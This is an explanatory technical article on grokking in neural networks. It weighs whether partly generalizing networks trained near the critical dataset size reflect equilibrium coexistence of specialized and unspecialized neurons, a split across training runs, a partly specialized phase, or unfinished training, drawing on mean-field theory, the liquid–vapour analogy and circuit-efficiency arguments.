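# Coexisting memorizing and generalizing neurons in grokking: phase coexistence or unfinished training

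## Grokking, phase coexistence and four readings of a half-generalizing network

Grokking is delayed generalization in some neural networks. The network first reaches perfect accuracy on its training examples while doing little better than guessing on examples it has not seen. Much later, its accuracy on the unseen examples (the test accuracy) climbs, often to 100%. Several physicists and computer scientists have compared this change to a phase transition, such as vapour condensing into water. The comparison raises a problem for training sets near the smallest size at which grokking happens, because some networks trained on them generalize only in part.

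### Modular addition

The standard task is addition modulo a prime number p, which means adding two whole numbers between 0 and p − 1 and keeping the remainder after division by p. With p = 97, 60 + 50 gives 13. There are p² ordered pairs of numbers, or 9,409 when p = 97. The experimenter randomly selects a share of these pairs for training (the training fraction) and uses the rest as the test set. The network receives each number as an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in the input shows that 13 comes after 12, and it can learn about the numbers only from how they combine. It can fit the training pairs by memorizing each one, which doesn't help on the test set. Or it can learn a general rule, which for modular addition usually consists of Fourier features, periodic weight patterns that each have a single frequency.

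Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) first reported the effect in *Grokking*, using a small transformer. In one run, they trained it on division modulo 97 with half of the table as training data. Training accuracy came close to perfect within 1,000 optimization steps, but test accuracy barely moved until about 100,000 steps and caught up only near a million. The delay grows steeply as the amount of training data falls. On another task, composing permutations of five objects, each percentage point of data removed around a training fraction of 25–30% lengthened the median time to 99% test accuracy by 40–50%. At that rate, going from 30% to 25% makes the wait five to eight times as long. Any experiment with a fixed number of steps will therefore reach a training fraction below which nothing generalizes, and the accuracy curves alone cannot show whether those networks would have generalized with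 more training.

In *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) proposed a lower limit on training-set size that does not depend on training time. A memorizing solution needs larger weights for every example added to the training set, whereas a general rule needs weights of the same size however many examples there are. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, should then favour memorization on small training sets and the rule on large ones, with the change occurring around a critical dataset size. Just above their estimate of this size, a few of their networks showed delayed improvement to middling test accuracy (83% in one example), which they named semi-grokking.

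### Equilibrium and the order of a transition

Phases, in physics, are states of a system at equilibrium, and ordinary network training need not have one. Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel (2023), in *Grokking as a First Order Phase Transition in Two Layer Networks*, chose a procedure that does: gradient descent in very small steps, with weight decay and with random noise added throughout. The gradient lowers the training loss L, weight decay of strength γ pulls the weights θ toward zero, and noise of strength σ keeps them moving. After a long enough time the weights still wander, but the probability of finding any given setting no longer changes. Up to normalization it is

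p(θ) ∝ exp( −[ L(θ) + (γ/2)‖θ‖² ] / σ² )

with σ² in the role of temperature. Neither the starting weights nor the elapsed time appears in the formula. Two networks at equilibrium under the same settings and data must look statistically alike, whatever their histories.

Most grokking experiments instead use AdamW, an optimizer with adaptive step sizes, for which this formula does not hold, so researchers often train many networks from different random seeds and use the collection to approximate the equilibrium distribution. In *Scaling and Renormalization in Neural Networks*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this with 30 networks on addition modulo 97, but warn that the two distributions differ. Each seed set both the initial weights and the choice of training pairs, so the variation between runs reflects randomness in both optimization and data sampling.

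An order parameter is a quantity that differs between two phases. For a liquid and its vapour it is the density. For a single neuron, Rubin and colleagues use the overlap Φ between the neuron's input weights and a feature of the rule to be learned. An unspecialized neuron fluctuates around zero overlap; a specialized neuron has locked onto the feature. At equilibrium the overlap has a probability of the form

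p(Φ) ∝ exp( −d · s(Φ) )

where d measures the size of the system (in one of their models it is the number of inputs) and s does not grow with d. The exponent d · s(Φ) is the action, and its lowest points are the likely states. Size matters a great deal here. Suppose s has two minima, one higher than the other by 0.05. At d = 20 the less favoured state is still about 0.37 times as probable as the favoured one (e⁻¹). At d = 400 the ratio is e⁻²⁰, or two in a billion. Truly abrupt transitions exist only in the limit of infinite size, a point that lecture notes on statistical physics from the University of Cambridge make repeatedly; in a finite system there is only a change that gets steeper as the system grows.

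In a continuous (second-order) transition, the lowest point of s moves away from zero gradually. In the textbook case, s = aΦ² + bΦ⁴ with b positive. The minimum is at Φ = 0 while a is positive. Once a turns negative, it is at Φ = ±√(−a/2b), which grows continuously from zero, much as the magnetization of iron does when the iron cools past its critical temperature. In a first-order transition, s has two separate minima, and the favoured value of Φ jumps when a different one becomes the lower. *Phase transitions*, a chapter of lecture notes from the University of Frankfurt, explains that entropy and volume stay continuous at a second-order transition but jump at a first-order one, where the substance also releases or absorbs latent heat. After a first-order crossing, the higher minimum may persist for a while. A system caught in it is metastable, like a vapour compressed slowly past the point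 of condensation, and can leave only when a fluctuation carries it over the barrier between the minima.

Whether grokking is a first-order transition is an open question outside Rubin and colleagues' setting. Bi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition*, trained 50 transformers per setting on modular addition, with p up to 397. As p grew, the change from poor to good generalization became steeper, around a training fraction of 0.42 in their denser set of runs. The fluctuations between seeds also kept growing, whereas in a smooth crossover they would have leveled off. The order of the transition remained unresolved because a statistic of the spread across seeds turned negative at the two largest primes, as expected of a first-order transition, but the seeds formed one cluster rather than two. Their order parameter is one number per network, which measures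 how far its internal activity concentrates in a few directions. The single cluster is therefore evidence against runs dividing into two groups, at least at the settings they examined, but it doesn't show whether each network contains two kinds of neuron.

### Liquid and vapour in one vessel

A liquid and its vapour can coexist in equilibrium only if they have the same temperature, pressure and chemical potential (roughly, the change in free energy when one particle is added). If their chemical potentials differed, particles would move from one phase to the other until the potentials were equal.

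The van der Waals equation, a simple model of a gas whose particles attract one another and take up room, shows where this balance lies. Below a critical temperature, its curve of pressure against volume has a wiggle, so that one pressure can correspond to three volumes. The smallest is the liquid and the largest the vapour. The middle one is unstable, since squeezing the fluid there would lower its pressure. The Maxwell construction finds the one pressure P* at which liquid and vapour coexist. Draw a horizontal line through the wiggle and adjust its height until the curve encloses equal areas above and below it. In symbols, with the integral taken along the curve from the liquid volume to the vapour volume,

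∫ P dV = P* · (V_vapour − V_liquid).

At 90% of the critical temperature, the van der Waals equation gives a coexistence pressure of 0.647 times the critical pressure. The volume per particle is then 0.60 times its critical value in the liquid and 2.35 times its critical value in the vapour.

The lever rule gives the share of particles in each phase. If the vessel allows an average volume v per particle,

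vapour share = (v − v_liquid) / (v_vapour − v_liquid).

For v = 1.2 this is (1.2 − 0.60) / (2.35 − 0.60), or 34%. Enlarging the vessel until v = 1.9 raises the share to 74%, while the pressure stays at 0.647 and the densities of the liquid and the vapour stay the same.

Whether liquid and vapour coexist over a range of conditions depends on what the experimenter holds fixed. If a piston with a constant weight on it sets the pressure, all of the vapour condenses slightly above P* and all of the liquid boils slightly below it. The two coexist only at exactly P*, in any proportion. If the experimenter sets the volume instead, compressing the vapour raises its pressure until droplets form. Condensed particles take up less room, so condensation lowers the pressure and stops before all of the vapour has condensed. Coexistence over a range of conditions needs this feedback, in which conversion weakens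 its own cause.

Rubin and colleagues argue that neurons have a feedback of the same kind. The discrepancy is the part of the target that the network's averaged output still misses. They loosely match it to the density of the fluid, although in the feedback it plays the role that pressure plays in the vessel. A large discrepancy favours specialization, but each neuron that specializes reduces the discrepancy, which weakens the drive on the remaining neurons to specialize. They calculate that specialized and unspecialized neurons stay in balance over a range of settings, which they call a mixed phase.

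The analogy is looser in two places. Neurons have no positions, so there are no literal droplets and no surface between the phases. An unspecialized neuron also may not be memorizing anything. To show that a network contains memorizing neurons as well as generalizing ones, researchers have to measure or remove particular neurons and show that the fit to particular training examples depends on them.

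### Four readings of a middling accuracy

Suppose that ten networks, trained near the critical dataset size, have an average test accuracy of 60%.

A half-generalizing network may be a stable mixture, with specialized and unspecialized neurons side by side at equilibrium. Varma and colleagues considered a similar case, in which training ends with a memorizing circuit and a generalizing circuit of about equal strength. A circuit is any internal mechanism that turns inputs into outputs, and it can run through every neuron in the network, so a mixture of circuits need not be a mixture of neurons.

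Instead, some runs may generalize while others memorize. If six networks generalize perfectly and four hardly at all, the average is about 60%, though no network is near that figure. The physical counterpart is a row of vessels under pistons at exactly P*, some full of liquid and others full of vapour. Varma and colleagues also allowed that training might settle wholly on one solution, and that which one might depend on the random initial weights. Averaged data can hide this split. Power and colleagues plotted accuracy against training fraction as a mean over three runs, so two successes and one failure would appear as 67%. Rubin and colleagues pooled neurons from 200 networks to estimate the distribution of overlaps, and two peaks in a pooled histogram could come from two kinds of neuron in every network or from two kinds of network.

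The networks may instead be in a distinct, partly specialized phase rather than a mixture of phases. Every neuron might be partly aligned with the rule, just as a magnet slightly below its critical temperature is weakly magnetized throughout. Or all the neurons might have specialized but together cover only some of the Fourier features that the complete rule needs.

The remaining possibility is that training was unfinished. The networks would improve or get worse if it went on, and 60% is just where the experimenter stopped. At any one moment, a vapor that is still condensing can look the same as liquid and vapor in stable coexistence. Waiting times grow steeply as training sets shrink, so this possibility is most serious for the smallest sets. Varma and colleagues guessed that many of their semi-grokked runs would have generalized fully with more time.

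The readings can overlap. For example, a set of runs may be split because some have not finished training. Four checks help to tell the readings apart.

| Check | Stable mixture | Split across runs | Partly specialized phase | Unfinished training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longer training | Accuracy and the share of specialized neurons stay put | Each run stays high or low; the average stays put | Accuracy stays put | Accuracy drifts or jumps, usually upward |
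| Opposite starting point (a network that already generalizes, trained further on the same small set) | Same middling accuracy and same share as from a random start | Each run ends high or low; more may end high than from a random start | Same middling accuracy as from a random start | Different accuracy from the two starts, with a gap that closes over time |
| Histogram of neurons in a single network | Two peaks, one at zero overlap and one at the rule | One main peak, whose place differs from run to run | No separate group at zero overlap | Any shape, two peaks included, but it shifts with time |
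| Larger networks under matched conditions | Peaks sharpen; the share settles between 0 and 1 and varies less between runs | Runs remain high or low; the range of conditions with mixed results narrows | The middling state persists and varies less between runs | No fixed outcome; the time needed may change |

Longer training can disprove a claim that a plateau is stable but cannot prove it, because a plateau of any length may end. A stronger check is to also train networks that start with the complete rule. If their accuracy falls to the same value that untrained networks climb to, that value is very likely the equilibrium one. A persistent gap means that at least one group is metastable or still changing. This check can also be faster. Varma and colleagues reported that they reached final accuracies much faster by ungrokking, which means training a grokked network further on too small a subset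 of the data, than by waiting for a fresh network to generalize.

The histogram has to come from one network at a time, for the same reason that applies to pooled neurons. Even then, two peaks do not rule out unfinished training, because neurons that switch one after another also form two groups during training.

Larger networks are informative only if the other settings change with them. Rubin and colleagues scale the width, the number of inputs and the noise together so that the balance between weight decay and the influence of the data stays the same. Bi and colleagues raised p but kept their transformer's width at 128. This makes the task larger relative to the network, and they acknowledge that the network's capacity could eventually become the limiting factor.

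## The mean-field theory in which part of the neurons specialize

A theory of coexistence has to give the probability of every possible setting of a neuron's weights and show that two very different settings can both stay likely over a range of conditions. Rubin and colleagues (ICLR 2024) derive such a theory for networks with one hidden layer. They start from a method that two of them developed with Gadi Naveh in *Separation of Scales and a Thermodynamic Description of Feature Learning* (Seroussi, Naveh and Ringel, 2021). The method replaces a large network of interacting neurons with independent neurons that all respond to the same averages, which physicists call a mean-field theory.

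### From a whole network to one neuron

For an input x with d coordinates, the output of the network is

f(x) = Σᵢ aᵢ φ(wᵢ · x)

where the sum runs over N hidden neurons. Neuron i multiplies the input by its input weights wᵢ, passes the result through a fixed nonlinear function φ, and contributes to the output in proportion to its output weight aᵢ. The training set has n examples x_μ with targets y_μ, and the loss is the squared error. The equilibrium distribution then has two factors:

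p(weights) ∝ exp( −N Σᵢ aᵢ²/2σ_a² − d Σᵢ |wᵢ|²/2σ_w² ) · exp( −Σ_μ [f(x_μ) − y_μ]² / 2σ² )

The first factor is the distribution that weight decay and noise would produce without data, in which the weights are Gaussian with variance σ_a²/N for each output weight and σ_w²/d for each input weight. The second factor makes weights that fit the data more likely. In Bayesian terms, the first factor is a prior, and the product is a posterior for data with noise of variance σ². Lowering σ² gives the data more influence, much as adding examples does.

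The output weights are easy to remove. With the input weights held fixed, the output is a sum of Gaussian variables, so it is Gaussian too, and its covariance between two training examples is

Q̃_μν = (σ_a²/N) Σᵢ φ(wᵢ · x_μ) φ(wᵢ · x_ν).

This matrix is the kernel. A large entry means that the network tends to give the two inputs similar outputs. The input weights now matter only through the kernel, which is an average over neurons. The neurons are still coupled, because the Gaussian density of f contains the inverse of Q̃, and the inverse of a sum does not split into one term per neuron.

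Seroussi and colleagues get around this with a Fourier identity that introduces an auxiliary variable t_μ for every training example:

density of f ∝ ∫ exp( −i t·f − ½ t·Q̃t ) dt

Here Q̃ appears without its inverse, so the exponent is a sum over neurons, each multiplied by products t_μ t_ν. The neurons now influence one another only through t. The mean-field step drops the product of the fluctuations of t_μ t_ν and of the kernel, so that each is multiplied only by the other's average. Replacing the kernel by its average is reasonable in a wide network, because the kernel is an average over many neurons and barely fluctuates. The variable t is not an average of this kind, so Seroussi and colleagues needed a separate calculation to show that the dropped term changes measurable quantities only by amounts of order 1/N. In fully connected networks they also scale down the output weights (mean-field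 scaling), which keeps each network's output close to the average output f̄.

The average of t turns out to be the discrepancy divided by σ², times an imaginary factor that makes its square negative. Write Δ_μ = y_μ − f̄(x_μ) for the discrepancy on example μ. Each neuron then has its own probability, proportional to exp(−S), with the action

S[w] = d|w|²/2σ_w² − (σ_a²/2Nσ⁴) · [ Σ_μ Δ_μ φ(w · x_μ) ]².

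The average of t_μ t_ν contains a further piece, which is smaller under mean-field scaling and which the theory ignores.

The first term of the action comes from weight decay and is lowest at w = 0. The second lowers the action of any neuron whose activity correlates with the network's remaining error over the training set. The sign of the correlation does not matter because the output weight can have either sign. Without the second term, every neuron's weights would fluctuate around zero as they would without data, and the kernel would never adapt to the task. This is the Gaussian process limit, the usual description of infinitely wide networks.

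The factor 1/N suggests that the second term should be negligible in any wide network, but the squared sum can grow like n². Seroussi and colleagues estimate the strength of the effect as

χ ≈ λ · (training error/σ²) · (n/N)

where λ is the size of the kernel's leading eigenvalues and itself grows with n. A network can therefore be wide enough for the mean-field step to work and still learn features strongly. The theory depends on this separation.

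### Two equations that determine each other

The action contains the discrepancy, which depends on what all the neurons do together. Two equations close the loop:

Q_μν = σ_a² ⟨ φ(w · x_μ) φ(w · x_ν) ⟩

f̄ = Q (Q + σ²I)⁻¹ y

The angle brackets mean an average over the probability exp(−S), and I is the identity matrix. One can solve the equations by starting with a guess for the discrepancy. The guess determines the action, which determines the distribution of weights, which determines the kernel Q. The kernel gives an average output and hence a discrepancy. If this differs from the guess, one adjusts the guess and repeats the calculation.

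The second equation is simplest when the target y is an eigenvector of Q with eigenvalue λ. Then the average output is λ/(λ + σ²) times the target, and the part still missing is

discrepancy = σ²/(λ + σ²) of the target.

If λ equals σ², the network outputs half of the target. If λ is nine times σ², only a tenth is missing.

Seroussi and colleagues solved their equations by approximating each neuron's distribution with a single Gaussian centred on zero, which the data can stretch along the target direction. In a trained three-layer convolutional network, the variance of the input weights was 0.254 along the target direction and 0.039 on average along random directions, yet the histograms stayed almost perfectly Gaussian. All the neurons had changed, and none had formed a separate group. Rubin and colleagues call this Gaussian feature learning. They extend the theory by allowing the action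 to have several minima, with one Gaussian around each, so that some neurons can lock onto a feature while others keep fluctuating around zero. *Mitigating the Curse of Detail* (2025), a later theory of how much data such learning needs, treats Gaussian feature learning and specialization as separate patterns and allows neurons in the same layer to follow different ones.

### How a second minimum appears

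Rubin and colleagues' first model shows why the action can have more than one minimum. The inputs are random Gaussian vectors, and the target depends on a single hidden direction w* of length 1:

y(x) = z + ε(z³ − 3z),  z = w* · x

The network has to find the direction and learn both the linear piece and the cubic piece. The nonlinear function φ is the error function, an S-shaped curve that levels off at −1 and 1. The order parameter is the overlap Φ = w · w*. When d is large, the fluctuations in all other directions average out and the action depends on Φ alone:

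S(Φ) = d · [ Φ²/2σ_w² − (2u/π) · (Φ²/D) · (b − 2cΦ²/D)² ],  D = 1 + 2σ_w² + 2Φ²

The numbers b and c are the discrepancies in the linear and cubic pieces, respectively. The quantity u = n²σ_a²/(σ⁴dN), which they call the effective interaction, increases with more data, less noise or a narrower network.

For small overlaps the last bracket is about b, so only the linear piece matters, and the network learns most of that piece early. With ε = −0.3 the missing cubic piece c is negative, and the bracket grows with the overlap because a neuron with a large overlap reaches the bend in its S-shaped curve, which resembles the missing cubic piece. A strongly aligned neuron can therefore lower its action in a way that a weakly aligned one cannot.

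Rubin and colleagues find that the new minima become as deep as the one at zero at u ≈ 30.2. With their starting settings (N = 700, d = 150, n = 3,000), this corresponds to a noise σ² of about 0.18. If we substitute these values into the formula, with σ_w² = 0.5 and the cubic piece wholly missing, the minima are level when about 29% of the linear piece is still missing. There is still a minimum at zero then, but with about a sixth of the curvature it would have without data. The other two minima lie near Φ = ±0.7, which Rubin and colleagues round to ±1. The favoured overlap thus jumps from zero to a distant value, which makes the transition first-order.

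The jump also reduces the number of examples needed. A network whose kernel cannot adapt does not favor cubic functions of w* · x over other cubic functions of the input, and Rubin and colleagues estimate that it would need about 500,000 examples here. The adaptive network learns the direction w* from the easy linear part of the target and reuses it for the cubic part. Rubin and colleagues do not claim to have proved that the number of examples needed grows more slowly with d in general.

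### Three phases and the feedback between them

The theory predicts the same sequence whether u rises through more data, less noise or smaller width. At low u, the action has a single lowest point, at zero, and all neurons are unspecialized, with at most a Gaussian stretch toward the target. At intermediate u, the minimum at zero and the minima away from it have equal action, up to differences that do not grow with system size. In this mixed phase, a randomly chosen neuron has a finite probability of being in either kind of minimum. At higher u, the minimum at zero has higher action than the others by an amount that grows with system size, and practically every neuron is specialized.

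Feedback through the discrepancy keeps the two minima level over a range of u. Without it, they would be level at only one value of u. Once the minimum away from zero is about as low as the one at zero, some neurons move there. They strengthen the kernel in the direction of the target, which brings the average output closer to the target and shrinks the discrepancy. The second term of the action contains the square of the discrepancy, so the minimum away from zero becomes shallower for every neuron, including those still at zero. If too many neurons specialized, that minimum would rise above the one at zero and specialized neurons would return, while if too few did, it would sink below and more would follow. Only one fraction of specialized neurons keeps the two minima level, and that fraction changes with u.

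Rubin and colleagues liken this balance to condensing vapour, but they don't name or draw a Maxwell construction. The condition that the two minima be equally deep still serves the same purpose, because it fixes the one value of the drive at which both kinds of neuron can exist.

The brake acts between neurons, but alignment can still reinforce itself within a neuron. *A simple mean field model of feature learning* (2025) describes a theory in which the learned part of the target stays at zero up to a critical dataset size and then rises abruptly, after which neurons that already align with the target receive disproportionately large updates.

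The mathematical treatment of the three phases is incomplete. In the cubic model, the formula for the action holds up to the transition and, by a heuristic argument, slightly beyond it. Rubin and colleagues follow the mixed phase to its end only in their second model, modular addition.

### Modular addition by hand

The second network receives the two numbers as a vector with 2p entries, two of which are 1 and the rest 0. Its neurons square their input, and it has p outputs, one for each possible answer. It trains on the complete addition table, so the symmetries of the table apply exactly. Shifting either number by a constant maps the table onto itself, and so does multiplying both numbers by the same nonzero constant. Because p is prime, multiplication can turn any nonzero frequency into any other. The kernel must therefore act the same way on all the target's frequencies, which makes the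 target an eigenvector of the kernel, so a single number a describes the discrepancy. |a| is 1 when the network has learned nothing and 0 when it outputs the whole target.

Let w_k and v_k be the amplitudes of frequency k in a neuron's weights for the first and the second number. The action splits into one independent part for each frequency:

S_k = p · [ ½(|w_k|² + |v_k|²) − U|w_k|²|v_k|² + (γ/6)(|w_k|⁶ + |v_k|⁶) ]

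U = u a²,  u = 2σ_a²p²/(Nσ⁴)

The middle term lowers the action when both sets of weights have the same frequency. As the weights grow, it grows faster than ordinary weight decay, so without a further penalty the action would fall without limit. The last term prevents this. Its strength is γ, which is not the strength of the ordinary weight decay.

Rubin and colleagues solve the resulting equation for a numerically, but the mixed phase is simple enough to work out on paper. The calculation that follows is this reference's own arithmetic and does not appear in their paper. At the minima the two amplitudes are equal, so put x = |w_k|² = |v_k|²:

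S_k = p · [ x − Ux² + γx³/3 ]

One minimum is at x = 0, where the action is 0. Another minimum at some x > 0 is equally deep if the slope and the action both vanish there:

1 − 2Ux + γx² = 0  and  1 − Ux + γx²/3 = 0

Twice the second equation minus the first leaves 1 − γx²/3 = 0. Hence

x* = √(3/γ),  U* = 2√(γ/3).

Neurons can occupy both kinds of minimum only if U equals U*, up to a tiny correction. U* depends only on the penalty, just as the coexistence pressure of a fluid depends on the temperature and not on the size of the vessel.

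The mixture begins when the network has learned nothing, |a| = 1, and the noise has fallen far enough for U to reach U*. Call this noise level σ_c². It satisfies σ_c⁴ = 2σ_a²p²/(NU*). As the noise falls further, u keeps growing like 1/σ⁴, and since u a² has to stay at U*, the discrepancy must fall in proportion to the noise:

|a| = σ²/σ_c²

The kernel equation says that |a| = σ²/(λ + σ²). Both hold only if λ = σ_c² − σ². According to the paper's appendix B.3, λ is σ_a² times the average of |w_k|²|v_k|². Specialized neurons contribute x*² to this average and unspecialized ones almost nothing, so λ is σ_a²x*² times the specialized share. This gives a lever rule:

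specialized share = (σ_c² − σ²) / (σ_a² x*²)

Rubin and colleagues' example has N = 1,000, p = 401, σ_a² = 0.002/N and γ = 0.0001, which give x* = 173, U* = 0.01155 and σ_c² = 0.236. The denominator is 0.000002 × 30,000 = 0.06, so the share of specialized neurons reaches 100% at σ² = 0.236 − 0.06 = 0.176.

| Noise σ² | Discrepancy, as a share of the target | Specialized share at each frequency |
|---|---|---|
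| 0.25 | 1.00 | 0% |
| 0.22 | 0.93 | 27% |
| 0.20 | 0.85 | 60% |
| 0.18 | 0.76 | 93% |
| 0.17 | 0.73 | 100% |

In the paper's numerical solution, the mixture runs from about 0.227 to 0.175, and |a| falls from 1 to 0.7. The lower ends agree closely. The upper ends differ by 4%, and it isn't clear why, because the corrections to the equal-depth condition are much too small to account for it. The share goes from 1% to 99% as the minimum away from zero moves from 6 units of action above the minimum at zero to 3 units below it, which requires a change in U of only one part in 15,000.

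With the same numbers, the feedback is strong. At σ² = 0.20, the balanced share of specialized neurons is 60%. If 70% were specialized, the discrepancy would be 0.83 instead of 0.85, and the specialized minimum would lie about 6,100 units of action above the minimum at zero. If 50% were specialized, it would lie about 8,100 units below. Since probability falls exponentially with the action, neither share could last at equilibrium.

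The lower end of the range depends on a doubtful prefactor. The Fourier transform in appendix B.2 implies a λ 4p² times the value printed in B.3, a factor of about 643,000 for p = 401. The kernel that B.1 gives for the unspecialized state implies the same factor. Only the printed λ reproduces the end point near 0.175. With the larger λ, a tiny specialized share is enough to keep the discrepancy small. The share at each frequency would stay below about six in a million however low the noise, and at these settings there would be no phase in which all neurons are specialized. That phase would return only with a far stronger penalty, at γ around 900 or more.

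The prefactor also affects the large-system limit. To make their saddle-point calculation exact, Rubin and colleagues multiply p by √β and N by β², divide σ² and σ_a² by β, and let β grow. This scaling leaves u unchanged. With the printed λ it also leaves the specialized share unchanged, but with the larger λ the share would shrink like 1/β, so a corrected theory would need a different scaling to keep a finite share of specialized neurons. The prefactor does not affect the start of the mixture at σ_c², the pinning of U or the form of the lever rule.

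### What the penalty does to the two kinds of neuron

Rubin and colleagues chose the sixth-power penalty because it keeps the frequencies separate. In the action above, a neuron's state at one frequency has no influence on its state at another. This matters for any claim about two kinds of neuron, because the share in the lever rule is the share of neurons specialized at a given frequency, not the share specialized at one or more frequencies.

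With p = 401 there are 200 independent frequencies, since k and p − k always have the same amplitude. If 1% of neurons are specialized at each frequency, the chance that a neuron is unspecialized at all 200 is 0.99²⁰⁰, or 13%. At 5% it is about one in 28,000. For most of the calculated mixture, nearly every neuron would therefore be specialized at many frequencies and unspecialized at the others. When the share is 60%, for example, a neuron would be specialized at about 120 frequencies and unspecialized at about 80. The cubic model doesn't have this problem because it has only one feature to learn, so each neuron is either specialized or not.

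A penalty on the sixth power of the weights themselves, rather than of their Fourier amplitudes, would couple the frequencies and might restore the division between specialized and unspecialized neurons. Rubin and colleagues call such a penalty more natural and say that an approximate treatment gave similar qualitative results, but they don't calculate what share of neurons would then specialize. They also note that the weights near the nonzero minimum match the cosine-shaped weights in Andrey Gromov's earlier solution of the same task. This match supports the predicted shape of the specialized neurons' weights but doesn't show that unspecialized neurons exist alongside them.

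### Equilibrium, time and training data

The theory describes the equilibrium distribution of weights but not how long training takes to reach it. In their review of this line of work, *Applications of Statistical Field Theory in Deep Learning*, Ringel, Rubin and colleagues (2025) acknowledge that entropy barriers or slow drift among weight settings with nearly zero loss could delay equilibrium. They argue that in practice quantities averaged over the whole network settle about as fast as the loss does. Individual layers, however, can be much slower. In the deeper networks that Seroussi and colleagues trained, the output layer became independent of its earlier state after roughly a thousand passes through the data, while the input layer could take a million or more. To get around this, they sampled 98 and 234 separately initialized networks.

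First-order transitions make the problem worse, because a neuron has to cross the barrier between two minima. In the modular example the barrier at coexistence is 4px*/27, or about 10,300 units of action (calculated by hand from the formula for S_k). No noisy training run would cross a barrier that high. At these settings the mixture is a property of the equilibrium formula, and each neuron in a real network might stay in whichever minimum it reached first. Far below σ_c² the barrier for an untrained network would be lower, but the equilibrium state there would no longer be a mixture.

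Some theories do describe the course of training over time. *Phase Transitions for Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) includes simulations with 5,000 input coordinates in which the target depends on the size, but not the sign, of the input's projection on a hidden direction. The predicted threshold for learning this direction is about six training examples per input coordinate. With five, the network's overlap with the direction stayed near zero throughout training. With 15, the network found the direction at about time 100, after overfitting, and with 50 it learned quickly and hardly overfitted. The delay grows as the number of examples per coordinate falls toward the threshold. An equilibrium theory can predict such a threshold, but not the delay.

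The theory of Rubin and colleagues also omits the gap between training and test accuracy that defines grokking, because it replaces sums over training examples with integrals over all possible inputs. They write that this approximation "washes out the generalization phenomena associated with Grokking". The theory then depends on n and σ² only through n/σ², so it makes the same predictions for a small, clean dataset and a large, noisy one with the same ratio. The modular model has no test set, and the noise stands in for the amount of data. Rubin and colleagues did train finite cubic-teacher networks that show both the transition and delayed generalization, but their equations do not describe the delay.

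The theory predicts a partial reduction in the loss, but its modular calculation does not predict an intermediate accuracy. In that calculation, the average output is (1 − |a|) times the target, so its largest entry is the right answer whenever |a| is below 1. An average over many equilibrium networks would therefore answer every pair correctly at any specialized share above zero. A test accuracy of 60% would have to come from individual networks varying around the average or from pairs missing from the training set, and the calculation includes neither.

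The theory also doesn't establish any sense in which the neurons around zero are memorizing neurons. Their kernel gives the same weight to all (p − 1)² functions that combine a nonzero frequency in each number, so a network made only of such neurons would need on the order of p² examples, essentially the whole table, to learn addition. Trained on half of the table, it might fit those pairs without getting the rest right. That would be a property of all the neurons together, and it doesn't imply that any one of them stores particular examples.

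## Other theories of the trained optimum

The mixture in the mean-field theory depends on feedback through the discrepancy. Theories that omit this feedback, or that compare something other than single neurons, predict a different optimum near the critical dataset size. These include the theory that introduced the critical dataset size.

### Why memorizing gets more expensive

Varma and colleagues rank circuits by their efficiency. A network gives each possible answer a score, called a logit, and picks the answer with the highest one. An efficient circuit produces large logits from a small parameter norm, which is the square root of the sum of its squared weights. Once every training answer is right, multiplying all the logits by a constant above 1 lowers the training loss further, so the gradient keeps increasing the norm while weight decay reduces it. Where the two balance, a circuit that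 produces larger logits from the same norm should be the stronger one.

One argument that memorizing gets less efficient as the data grow compares a network trained to its optimum on some set of examples with a second network trained on the same set plus one more. The second cannot be more efficient, because it would then reach a similar training loss on the original set with a smaller weight norm, and the first would not be optimal. If the first network already answers the extra example correctly, its weights don't have to change, but otherwise they must grow to fit it. A general rule always handles the new example already, while a lookup table almost never does.

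To check this, Varma and colleagues trained one-layer transformers on addition modulo 113. They obtained pure memorizers by giving the training pairs random answers. For pure generalizers, they used large training sets and kept a network only if more than 95% of its logit norm came from the trigonometric functions that make up the rule. At a given logit size, the memorizers needed more parameter norm as the training set grew, while the generalizers needed the same amount throughout. However, the memorizers' norms varied much more across seeds than the generalizers' did, and the best memorizers were more efficient than the generalizers. The dataset size at which the two are equally efficient therefore varies between runs.

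### One circuit or a blend

A circuit that needs less parameter norm than another to produce the same logits may not eliminate the other. Varma and colleagues address this question in Theorem D.4 of their appendix. They scale every circuit C_i so that all produce logits of the same average size, and write P_i for the parameter norm that circuit i needs at that scale. The network's output is the sum of the circuits, each multiplied by a nonnegative weight w_i.

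The cost of scaling a circuit up depends on a number κ. In a ReLU network with κ layers and no bias terms, multiplying every parameter by c multiplies the output by c^κ. To multiply the output by w, the norm therefore has to grow only by w^(1/κ). The loss is then

L(w) = L_train( Σᵢ wᵢCᵢ ) + (α/q) Σᵢ ( wᵢ^(1/κ) Pᵢ )^q

where α is the strength of weight decay and q = 2 is its usual form. The theorem assumes that all circuits produce identical logits on the training set. Under that assumption, the weights that minimize the loss obey one of two rules:

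- If κ ≥ q, then wᵢ = 0 for every circuit whose norm Pᵢ is above the smallest.
- If 0 < κ < q, then wᵢ is proportional to Pᵢ^(−qκ/(q−κ)).

Because the circuits produce identical logits, the training loss depends only on their total weight. Moving weight between circuits therefore changes only the penalty, to which circuit i contributes Pᵢ^q · wᵢ^(q/κ). When κ is above q, each additional unit of weight on a circuit adds less penalty than the one before, so the penalty is lowest when one circuit has all the weight. Suppose κ = 4 and q = 2, with two circuits of norm 1 and 1.1 and a total weight of 2. The penalty is 1 + 1.21 = 2.21 with one unit on each circuit, but only √2, or 1.41, with both units on the smaller-norm circuit. When κ is below q, each additional unit adds more penalty than the one before, and a small amount of weight on an unused circuit adds almost none, so every circuit gets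 some weight. With κ = 1.2, the penalty is 3.17 with both units on the smaller-norm circuit and 2.19 at the best division. At that division the marginal penalties, which are proportional to Pᵢ^q · wᵢ^(q/κ − 1), are equal, and solving for wᵢ gives the second rule.

Varma and colleagues used κ = 1.2 and q = 2 in the simulation that illustrates their theory, with norm 1 for the generalizing circuit and norm 2 for the memorizing one. The exponent qκ/(q − κ) is then 2.4/0.8 = 3, so the ratio of the generalizing circuit's weight to the memorizing circuit's is 8 to 1. If the memorizing norm is 1.1 instead, the ratio is only 1.33 to 1. The table gives the generalizing circuit's share of the total weight for q = 2 and several values of κ.

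| Memorizing norm ÷ generalizing norm | κ = 1.2 | κ = 1.8 | κ above 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 11% | under 0.001% | 0% |
| 0.9 | 42% | 13% | 0% |
| 1.0 | 50% | 50% | 0% or 100% |
| 1.1 | 57% | 85% | 100% |
| 2.0 | 89% | over 99.999% | 100% |

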